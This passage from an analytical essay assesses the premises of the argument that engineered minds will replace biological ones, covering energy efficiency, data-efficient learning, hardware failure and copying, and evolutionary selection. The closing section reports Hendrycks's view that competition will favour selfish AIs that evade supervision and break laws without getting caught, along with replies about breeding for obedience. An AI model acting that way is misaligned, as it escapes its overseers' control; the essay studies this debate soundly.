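1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 95 per cent of a train of thought could be divided perfectly among processors, ten processors would make it 6.9 times faster and a thousand would make it 19.6 times faster. A million would make it just under 20 times faster, because the last 5 per cent would take as long as before.

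The computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people use extra processors mainly to take on larger problems, in which the divisible part grows and the sequential part stays about the same. A mind with a thousand times the hardware might not finish a thought much sooner, but it could consider many more possibilities in the same time. Sotala compares this to having a larger working memory. The speed of human perception suggests that much of intelligence can be divided in this way. People recognise a face within a few tenths of a second, which leaves time for only a few dozen neural firings in sequence, so most of the work must happen in parallel.

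Where machines can also speed up the sequential steps, even small differences in speed add up. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. The benefit depends on the task. A mathematician who thought 45 times faster might prove theorems 45 times faster, but a chemist would still have to wait for the reaction to finish.

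### What limits size

Size is probably a more secure advantage for computers than speed. A human baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis, so much of the brain's growth has to come after birth. Brain tissue also uses far more energy than muscle, about 11 watts per kilogram against 0.4, according to figures Carlsmith cites. The brain uses about 20 of the body's roughly 100 watts, and the blood has to carry nearly all of that away as heat.

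Signals also have farther to travel in a large brain. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, signals would take twice as long to cross it unless the fibres conducted twice as fast. To double its speed, an insulated nerve fibre needs about twice the diameter, and so four times the cross-section. A larger brain therefore has to give up more of its volume to wiring or accept slower communication. These limits are not absolute, since a sperm whale's brain weighs more than five times as much as a human one. Designers might be able to relax them by redesigning the biology, but nobody living today can get round them.

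Heat, power and distance also limit computers, but at a much larger scale, because owners can add capacity by building another data hall. *AI energy use* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest training runs, which fit a model's parameters to data, draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as five million human brains. Epoch AI expects the largest runs in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

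The world's AI hardware already uses tens of gigawatts, which is within about a factor of ten of the roughly 160 gigawatts used by eight billion human brains. However, much of that hardware processes many separate requests, and running ten thousand conversations at once does not make a data centre one very large mind. During training, by contrast, thousands of chips work on one model.

### The energy comparison

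Comparing the energy efficiency of brains and computers requires an estimate of how much computing is equivalent to a brain's work. Without one, there is little basis for calling biology inefficient, as some people do, or for concluding the opposite because a brain runs on the power of a dim light bulb while AI companies need power stations.

Carlsmith builds such an estimate from the synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. In the simplest model, each signal adds the strength of its synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes about one floating-point operation (an addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point). Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal to cover more of the synapse's behaviour and the changes involved in learning, which gives a range of 10¹³ to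 10¹⁷ operations per second. Working out when each neuron should fire gives a similar range of totals, based on 100 operations a second per neuron in a crude model and a million in a detailed one.

As a check, Carlsmith took a program that recognises images about as accurately as people do on one standard test. Running it ten times a second takes 10¹⁰ operations per second. Scaling this up to a whole brain requires guesses about how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much better human vision is, and the resulting estimates range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith gives them little weight because it is hard to say what share of a brain region is used for one task.

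The true figure could also lie above the range. In one study, researchers needed a network performing about 10¹⁰ operations per second to imitate a single neuron of the cortex. If every neuron needed as much, the total would be 10²¹. Carlsmith thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that a brain's tasks require more than that. All these figures are estimates of how much computing would be enough to match what a brain does. It may not be meaningful to ask how many operations the brain itself performs.

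According to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin processors, or 2,500 watts for each processor and its share of the rest of the site. At its peak, the site performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule (one watt for one second) with 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers. Using 4-bit numbers may be fair to the brain, since Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that a synapse's strength holds only 4.7 bits. The table shows how much power such a site would need to match one brain, which uses 20 watts.

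| Operations per second that match a brain | Brain's equivalent operations per joule | Power needed with 16-bit numbers | Power needed with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6 W | 0.7 W |
| 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 63 W | 7 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 630 W | 71 W |
| 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 6,300 W | 710 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 63,000 W | 7,100 W |

The brain and the chips are equally efficient if the brain's work equals about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 3 × 10¹⁴ with 4-bit numbers. The brain is more efficient if its work equals more than this. Both figures lie inside Carlsmith's range, so any claim that biology is inefficient, or far more efficient, depends on the estimate it assumes. At 10¹⁵, which Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, the brain is about 4 to 30 times as efficient as the chips.

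Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, favors the brain more strongly, finding it about 30 to 3,000 times more efficient than chips. Sharma reasonably uses a lower figure for chips, 10¹² operations per joule, because real programs run well below the advertised peak. But his range for the brain starts at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which excludes the lower half of Carlsmith's range. If the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, even Sharma's less efficient chips would need only 10 watts to match it.

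The result also depends on which energy use is counted. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons are meaningful only if the author states this kind of convention. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives roughly 1.8 kilowatts for the Rubin processor alone, and using that figure instead of the site's 2.5 improves the chip's score by about 40 per cent. Counting only the brain, and not the body it needs to work, improves the human score much more, because the body uses five times as much energy.

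Comparing output avoids having to count operations in the brain. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a normal rate of speech and gets 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on NVIDIA chips used less energy per word than that, but only because the chips batched requests, meaning that they read the parameters once and applied them to many users' text together. If b requests share a batch, the energy per token is about

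(mb + k) / b,

where k is the energy needed to read the parameters and m is what each request adds. A user alone on the chip pays all of k, and a hundred users each pay a hundredth. A brain is efficient with a batch of one.

Words are also an awkward unit for the comparison. The 6 joules power a speaker's sight, hearing and balance as well as speech. Models often generate a lot of intermediate text for each word in the final answer. According to NVIDIA, agentic systems, which carry out tasks in many steps, use up to fifteen times as many tokens as older AI applications. The extra tokens could easily cancel any modest lead a model has in energy per word.

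### What physics allows

The long-run claim depends less on how efficient machines are today than on how efficient they could eventually become. The usual benchmark is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, as Carlsmith calculates.

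Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, nobody can tell from the answer which two numbers were added. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten and calculates a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times its estimate for today's chips. Even if the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations per second, the highest figure assumed in the table, its efficiency is still 6,000 times below the ceiling.

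Nobody knows how to build ordinary chips that come close to that ceiling, though. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip could still become about 200 times more efficient. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, it would be more efficient than the brain unless the brain does the equivalent of more than 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A presentation from Sandia National Laboratories (2023) gives a lower estimate, with conventional circuits only about tenfold from their limit. Even a tenfold improvement on today's chips would raise the break-even point only to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Silicon chips of the present kind would then overtake the brain if its work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ operations per second, but might never do so if the upper part of Carlsmith's range is right.

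Reversible computing might get past both estimates. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it does not have to erase anything. In the addition above, it could keep the 23 along with the 81 and recover the 58 from them. In theory any computation can work this way, and experts Carlsmith consulted thought the extra time and memory would be manageable. Building hardware that wastes little energy in other ways is hard, though, and reversible computers are still experimental.

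Some writers think the brain is already close to its own limits. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the energy the brain uses to send signals along its fibres is within about tenfold of the minimum for its layout. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues against this view. Both could be partly right. A brain might be close to the minimum for sending signals through the amount and kind of wiring it has, yet thousands of times above the minimum for doing the same work in some other way, and engineers can choose a different layout and different wires.

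The premise that engineered minds have a higher ceiling therefore looks safe if it covers every material and method that engineers might use, and less safe if it covers only better versions of today's chips. The premise might hold even without much improvement in efficiency, because people can supply machines with more power, though not without limit. Sharma calculates that all the energy humanity uses, spent on computing at 10¹² operations per joule, would support about two billion brain-equivalents at 10¹⁶ operations per second each. If that estimate of the brain is right, machines with human-level minds could not outnumber people on today's energy supply until chips improved. Sharma's uncertainty about the brain alone, however, could move the two billion figure tenfold either way.

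### Learning from a child's share of words

The brain's clearest advantage over computers is that it learns from little data. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three. For age 13, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses about 100 million words, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates between 100 million and a billion. NVIDIA's example of a large training job uses 100 trillion tokens, or about 77 trillion words, which is roughly 80,000 to 800,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard.

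The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. A model trained on that much text learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which few 13-year-olds know. A child also sees and handles the things people talk about, and gets answers to questions. And the child starts with ways of learning that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

It is a fairer test to train models on about as many words as a child hears, and they do badly at parts of it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, scored 65 per cent on a test of difficult grammar after training on 10 million words. It did hardly better than chance at forming questions. Increasing the training data to 100 million words brought little improvement in the areas where models had done poorly, so a shortage of this sort of data does not seem to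 be the problem.

Frank studied how learning changes as children hear more words, using parents' repeated reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, each time a child hears a word adds to a total for that word, and the child can say it once the total reaches a threshold. An exponent, κ, describes how learning speeds up with age. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds that the child says a given word by 2 to the power κ. If every hearing counted equally, κ would be 1 and the odds would double. The estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplied the odds by more than 1,500. When Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed close to 1.

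Older children, then, get much more from each word they hear. Frank suggests that they process speech faster and use the language they already know to work out the rest. The evidence comes from a statistical fit to parents' reports, not an experiment, and it does not separate the effects of learning from those of brain growth. The language models were also small. Larger ones can learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but usually only after training on far more words than any child hears.

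The energy gap is large too. A body that uses 100 watts for 25 years consumes about 22 megawatt-hours, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with training a model of 10 billion parameters, a small one by current standards. A 100-megawatt training run lasting three months would use 216,000 megawatt-hours, enough to sustain about ten thousand people from birth to age 25. Epoch AI compares the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, to a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans, and adds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and discarded models. But a model needs to be trained only once, however many copies of it run. If the model from the 100-megawatt run did the work of more than ten thousand people, its final training run would have used less energy than their bodies did by age 25.

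Machines may not always learn this inefficiently. *Baby Scale* (2026) attributes the data gap to the design of the models, the way companies train them and the kind of data they use, all of which engineers can change. Forethought offers a rough guess that better software could eventually multiply what a given amount of computing achieves by about a trillion. It reasons partly that learning could be more efficient than it is in humans, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution never searched systematically for the best way to learn. The more modest claim that machines could learn as efficiently as children has better support, because children show that such learning is physically possible. Silicon would be unable to match them only if such learning depended on something that only living tissue can do, and none of these studies has found such a thing.

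## Durability, repair and copying

The third premise of the argument for replacement is that engineered minds last longer than biological ones and are easy to copy. Slow learning matters less for a machine that never has to learn the same thing twice. Writers who hold this premise often call living tissue fragile, a word that covers several properties: how long the parts last, whether they can be replaced, what conditions the whole tolerates, whether it can repair itself and, for a mind, whether its knowledge survives the body. Brains do badly on some of these and extremely well on others.

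### Ageing, heat and distance

A person of 30 in a rich country has roughly a one in a thousand chance of dying within a year. If the risk stayed at that level, people would live for another thousand years on average. Instead, the risk doubles about every eight years, and nobody on record has reached 123. Neurons are durable, and people lose only about a tenth of those in their cortex between the ages of 20 and 90. But the body replaces hardly any of the lost neurons, and the rest depend on a heart and blood vessels that wear out.

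Brains also need mild surroundings. They work only within a few degrees of 37°C, and several minutes without oxygen can destroy them. Dick argues that machines would better tolerate vacuum, extreme temperatures, radiation and acceleration, citing MacGowan and Ordway but giving no measurements. He is right about temperature, since chips built to military standards work from about −55 to 125°C. Radiation is less clear-cut, because cosmic rays are a likely cause of memory errors even in data centres on the ground, according to Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). Heat can also slow chips, and in space there would be no air to cool them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training speed of Meta's language model Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat.

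Rees nevertheless considers the Earth's biosphere far from ideal for advanced machines and expects them to do their grandest building in space. Lifespan matters a great deal there because the distances are so long. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, which would take 75,000 years to reach at the speed of NASA's Voyager 1 probe, or 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft has gone. Someone who sent a question to a planet 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for the answer. Dick cites the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, who thought such exchanges would interest very long-lived beings much more than people. A machine could be switched off for most of a long trip, while a biological crew could make the longest journeys only over successive generations or in some kind of suspended animation that nobody has yet achieved.

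### What living tissue does for itself

Bodies are much better than machines at repairing themselves. Skin closes over a small cut within days, the lining of the gut renews itself in about a week, and cells keep rebuilding their own proteins. The raw materials are food, water and air. Two people can also produce a new human brain by having a child, which requires no special equipment or technical knowledge.

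No chip can repair a broken transistor, though some can switch to spare memory cells. Making a replacement chip takes hundreds of processing steps, very pure chemicals from several countries, and lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced of these machines. If that supply chain broke down for a few decades, most of today's AI hardware would probably fail, but people would still have children.

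Cells have also been copying themselves for more than three and a half billion years, through ice ages and asteroid impacts, with nobody to maintain them. Individual brains are fragile, but the line of descent that produces them has lasted longer than any other known machinery. It passes on genes but not an individual's memories, so even a clone of a great mathematician would have to learn to count.

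### How often AI hardware fails

Most AI models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and a typical server holds eight of them. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of these interruptions. The chips ran for a total of about 2,420 GPU-years (16,384 × 54/365), so there were 0.17 interruptions per GPU-year, or 1.4 per server-year.

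Other companies and research groups have published comparable figures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate for a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean project that used B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year with 128 second-hand V100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. The table converts their counts to yearly rates, assuming eight GPUs per server.

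| Hardware | Events | Per server-year | Per GPU-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training | 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Meta research cluster 1 | 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| Meta research cluster 2 | 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Meta training on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days | 0.84 | 0.10 |
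| B200 cluster | 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| Second-hand V100s | 58 incidents in a year on 128 GPUs | – | 0.45 |

A server doing this kind of work therefore causes a stoppage about once or twice a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a lower rate from IBM, 2 to 5 per cent a month or roughly 0.24 to 0.6 a year, but IBM counted only hardware failures. The rates are not strictly comparable, because each group defined failure differently. Failures also tend to be concentrated in a few servers. In the B200 cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Meta found 40 such servers in its two research clusters, less than 2 per cent of either, and finding them helped cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14 to 4 per cent.

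Machines can usually recover from an interruption. *Leto* (2026) cites reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. Of the 58 incidents in the second-hand cluster, only 8 required a new part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. Old chips can therefore be quite dependable, and newer ones are not always better. One production study found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on the older A100s, although the H100s had 2.4 times as much memory.

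Very large systems fail often even when their parts last for years. Suppose that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 100,000 network links, and that each link runs for five years on average before failing. Five years is 2.6 million minutes, so one of the links will fail about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) gives a similar estimate of less than half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval for all kinds of failure at 18 minutes, but the rate in their own 32,000-GPU job would imply a failure about every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

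Frequent failures are a serious problem if all the chips have to work in step. At 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, for training. Salpekar and colleagues divided the chips into groups of several thousand, each of which holds the whole model and trains on its own share of the data. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the others continue. This raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent. A computer can therefore be designed to keep working when a chip fails, as a brain does when a neuron dies.

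Without spare parts, though, this hardware would not last long. The second-hand cluster needed one replacement a year for every 16 GPUs. At that rate, only about 7 per cent of a spacecraft's machines would still work after 42 years, while roughly four in five of a crew aged 30 at launch would still be alive if they died at the same rate as people in a rich country. Some electronics last much longer. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, was still sending data more than 45 years later, and when part of its memory failed in 2023, engineers on Earth got round the fault by moving the affected code elsewhere. But Voyager's computers were simple and built for a long mission, and nobody designs data-centre equipment that way. People would outlast today's AI hardware over decades, but neither would survive 75,000 years without repair or replacement.

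### Mortal computation

A brain stores what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses, and those strengths are useful only to the neurons they connect. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. An older analogue computer could pass on its knowledge only by training a younger one to mimic its outputs. This is roughly what teachers do with pupils, and Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process".

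The low-power analogue machines that engineers might build would be mortal too. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that digital chips use energy to emulate a calculation in exact steps, whereas analogue hardware can save energy by letting its own physics perform the calculation. But no two analogue devices are exactly alike, so a network trained on one would not work properly on another. The second and third premises of the argument for replacement are therefore in tension, because if engineers can match the brain's energy efficiency only with such hardware, the resulting minds will be about as mortal as ours.

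*Mortal Computation* (2023) treats the same bond between a mind and its hardware as the basis of intelligence. On its account, an agent's behaviour stems from a drive to preserve itself in a changing environment, so software that could run anywhere would lack something important. This resembles Seth's view that experience is part of how an organism stays alive. The paper's approach might be a good way to design robots that look after themselves, but it does not show that portable software cannot do the same tasks. Existing AI models are portable, and they have proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

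A digital model keeps what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights. As long as somebody has stored them, the model can survive the destruction of every computer it ran on. Copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose that n copies start with the same weights, w, and each studies different data. If copy i would change the weights by Δwᵢ, all of them can adopt

w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n.

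Copies of a model can share what they learn by exchanging weights, because a given weight plays the same part in every copy. The synapses of two people don't correspond in this way, so people have to put what they know into words. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second. A model with 100 billion weights of one byte each contains 800 billion bits, which would take about 650 years to recite at that rate. A 10-gigabit connection, which is fast but ordinary, can transfer them in 80 seconds.

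In his lecture at the University of Bristol, Hinton said that digital models are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. The raw transmission rates differ by more, about 250 million times, but many of the bits in a model are redundant, and a good teacher can convey a useful idea in one sentence. Averaging two models' weights generally fails if the models trained separately from different starting points, because their weights do not correspond. Companies also usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so copies talking to different customers share nothing until the next round of training. During training, however, sharing is routine. In Meta's system, for example, groups of chips exchange what they have learned at every step, about every 20 seconds.

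### Raising a person and copying a model

Raising a person is expensive as well as slow. Sotala cites a 2010 estimate that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, excluding university fees. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but a trained model can be copied, and the copy requires only hardware to run on.

A server with eight leading AI chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars, about as much as raising a child. But a manufacturer can deliver it in months, it can serve many users at once, and the owner can load a better model when one comes out. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think that with reproduction this fast, population changes that would take people centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime, until some other resource ran short.

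They also point out that owners would have an economic reason to delete old digital minds often, because a fully trained mind of the newest type can immediately replace a deleted one. Digital minds might then have much shorter actual lives than people, despite their very long potential lifespans. This does not help biological minds compete, since newer digital minds take the place of the deleted ones.

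Copying changes what a hardware failure costs. During training, engineers regularly save the model's state, and after a failure they return to the latest saved version. Saving takes time, so there is a best interval between saves. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* gives a standard approximation:

T = √(2wM),

where w is now the time needed to save and M is the average time between failures. For a job on 16,384 GPUs, the study projects a failure every 1.8 hours. If saving takes five minutes, the best interval is about 33 minutes, and the average failure wipes out some 16 minutes of learning. When a person dies, everything they learned and did not pass on is gone.

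A finished model is safer still, because any number of sites can store it. Suppose three sites each have a 6 per cent chance of losing their copy in a given year. If the losses are independent and nobody replaces a lost copy, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.06³, or about 1 in 4,600. If somebody checks the copies every month and restores any that are missing, the risk falls to about 1 in 670,000 a year, even though the sites themselves are no more reliable.

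The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that copies fail independently, because identical copies have identical flaws. At one point in late 2023, a single driver bug was the main cause of failed jobs in one of Meta's research clusters. An attacker who found a way to corrupt one copy of a model could probably corrupt the rest in the same way. If an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would ruin every copy, the yearly risk of losing the model is at least 1 in 1,000, however many copies exist. People's differences protect them a little from shared risks like this, since an epidemic rarely kills everybody.

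Copying can also spread errors. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that had been producing wrong numbers, mostly without warning. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jumped above 10 million. Finding the faulty servers took between several hours and several days. Living cells make copying errors too, but engineers can restore a version saved before the damage, which bodies cannot do.

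### Who repairs the machines

Butler expected people to survive because machines would need them for repairs, and in 2026 machines still do. Software already does much of the diagnosis. Only three of the 419 interruptions to Llama 3's training required significant manual intervention. When Salpekar and colleagues tested their diagnostic tool on about 1,500 deliberately caused faults, it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases and a few candidates in the rest. Automation does less well when a fault persists. In the B200 cluster, only 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts got the job running again, although Lablup found that manual recovery succeeded even less often, at 12.5 per cent.

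Replacing a broken part still usually requires a person. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (TechRepublic, August 2026) summarises WIRED's reporting on Meta's attempts to automate such work. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots on network cables at its data centre in Altoona, Iowa. It is trying out other robots for restarting servers and reseating components. The cabling robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. One employee thought a successful version could remove up to 80 per cent of the workload in some jobs, but Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 systems. Its inventory robots cannot tell a green status light from a red one because their cameras are greyscale.

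Microsoft Research is developing robots that handle optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light, and clean the ends of optical fibres. Human technicians can take hours or days to complete a repair, so a slow robot that is always on site might still save time. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution" in the field. These are early trials of a few machines, and AI has advanced quickly enough that their present speed is a poor guide to what robots will do in five years. Still, the trials show that routine maintenance without people is not yet normal practice, even at companies with strong reasons to want it.

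Reproduction is much harder for machines than maintenance. Machines that reproduced without help would have to mine and refine materials, run chip factories, build power stations, and make the robots that did all this. Automating 99 of every 100 tasks would greatly reduce the number of people involved, but the process would still stop if nobody was there to do the remaining one. The number of robots is also growing slowly. Fortune (2026) cites a Deloitte report that says sales of new industrial robots have stayed at about 500,000 a year since 2021 and forecasts a million a year by 2030. Living cells prove that self-reproducing machinery is possible, so the obstacles are engineering ones. However, no designed system has come close to making its own chips from raw materials.

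Engineered minds can surpass or outnumber people without overcoming those obstacles, as long as people find AI useful enough to keep repairing its hardware. They could not yet keep running without people. The power would probably fail first, leaving the stored models on disks and tapes with nothing to run them.

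## Whether more capable machines would displace biological minds

Minds that ran faster than brains, lasted longer and multiplied by copying would not automatically predominate. The fourth premise of the argument for replacement is that more capable things come to predominate, and the best evidence for it is our own species. People are weaker and slower than many animals, yet they and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, attribute this to intelligence. However, livestock account for more of that mass than people do. Cattle became numerous by being useful to a more intelligent species, so intelligence is not the only way to predominate. Anyone defending the premise has to explain how machines' abilities would lead them to predominate.

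### The Intelligence Principle

The most general mechanism is Dick's Intelligence Principle, which holds that culture evolves mainly through the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Dick points out that people and societies seek knowledge because it gives them an advantage, and that greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other hominids. He infers that a society able to raise its intelligence would put itself at risk by refusing. Genetic engineering is one way to raise intelligence, but he thinks the structure of the human brain limits how far that can go, so he expects AI to matter most.

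Dick concedes that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted, and that even a good one could not predict the future of our culture. He extrapolates his principle from one species, and his evidence supports only the weaker claim that a society that gains from knowledge has a reason to seek more of it. Such a society may still refuse some ways of getting it. Many countries, for example, forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

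Dick anticipates this objection. He allows that Moravec and others may underestimate moral resistance, since a dispute over replacing the species would be far larger than the American one over abortion. But he expects such objections to weaken over the long term as the Intelligence Principle takes effect. That reply is circular because it assumes people would eventually stop refusing, which is the point in dispute. The principle is more convincing when combined with Moravec's argument that societies which refused the machines would lose out to any that accepted them.

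### Counting civilisations

Dick applies the principle to the whole universe and estimates that one civilisation in a million is biological. He counts from when a civilisation enters the age of electronic computers. It is biological for the first hundred years. For the next nine hundred it may contain cyborgs and genetically engineered humans, and after that it is almost certainly postbiological. For the final estimate he treats the whole thousand years as biological.

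If civilisations arise at a steady rate, the number in each stage at any moment is proportional to how long the stage lasts. Let b be the length of the biological stage, p the length of the postbiological stage, and s the fraction of civilisations that survive to reach it. The biological share is then

b / (b + sp).

Setting b to a thousand years, p to a billion years and s to 1 gives Dick's figure of one in a million. But if only one civilisation in a thousand survives the biological stage, the biological share rises to about one in a thousand. If they all survive it but last only another 10,000 years, the share is one in eleven. Dick reports that astronomers' guesses for the lifetime of a technological civilisation have ranged from 10,000 years, among some pessimists, to about a million.

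*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) includes this uncertainty in its calculation. It uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by the fractions that go on to have planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by how long a technological civilisation lasts. De Visscher ran the equation at least 100,000 times for biological and for artificial civilisations, drawing each input at random from a wide range. Artificial civilisations had an extra requirement, the creation of an AI that could communicate between stars, but were assumed to last longer, with a median of a million years against a thousand. AI dominated the Milky Way in 48 per cent of runs and biology in 16 per cent. The galaxy had neither in the other 36 per cent.

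These results are not directly comparable with Dick's, because he estimated a share of civilisations and De Visscher estimated the chance that one kind dominates the galaxy. They also depend heavily on De Visscher's counting rule, which classed the galaxy as artificial whenever a run produced more than one artificial civilisation, however many biological ones it also contained. In a second set of runs, which gave both kinds the same range of lifetimes, the median number of biological civilisations was about a hundred times that of artificial ones, yet 48 per cent of runs still counted as dominated by AI. De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that AI would spread between the stars much faster than its makers. He therefore assumes that AI predominates wherever it exists, and calculates only how often it exists.

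Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, disputes that assumption. He accepts that advanced civilisations become postbiological but doubts that they would want to expand. The urges to fill every habitat and leave many descendants come from natural selection acting on genes, and a mind that reproduces by copying files has no genes to pass on. He expects most such civilisations to resemble city-states rather than empires, staying near home and using what they have more efficiently. A compact civilisation avoids long signal delays. It could also draw on the gravitational energy of a dead star, which he puts at ten or more times what the star released by fusion. Astronomers have found no galaxy visibly rebuilt by an empire, though he grants that this alone is not conclusive.

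But selection does not require genes. If a thousand postbiological civilisations stay at home and one sends out copies of itself, most of the inhabited systems in the galaxy could eventually belong to the one that expanded. Ćirković adds that expansion takes a lot of resources and that efficient neighbours might stop an expander, but those claims are about resources and power rather than motives. Even if he is right, only biological minds around other stars would benefit, because a city-state civilisation would still make intensive use of its home system, where its makers live.

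### Selection among machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection is likely to shape AI. AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: they vary, new ones resemble the old ones developers build them from, and some spread more than others as customers adopt some and drop others. Hendrycks expects competition to push firms and armies into giving the most effective systems more authority and less supervision. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning they behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

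Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and that domestic animals meet them too. Breeders have long selected for docility, and AI developers can likewise choose which systems to copy. Developers can also foresee some effects of a change, make large changes at once, and borrow ideas from competitors, so the process is much less blind than evolution in the wild. Intense market competition could favour obedient AIs if customers wanted obedience. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which lines of AI receive computing power.

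Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In a later exchange, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that the two sides agree on this but disagree about how close such a situation is. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, credits them with a useful distinction between "breeder" evolution, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" evolution, in which selection arises without human direction.

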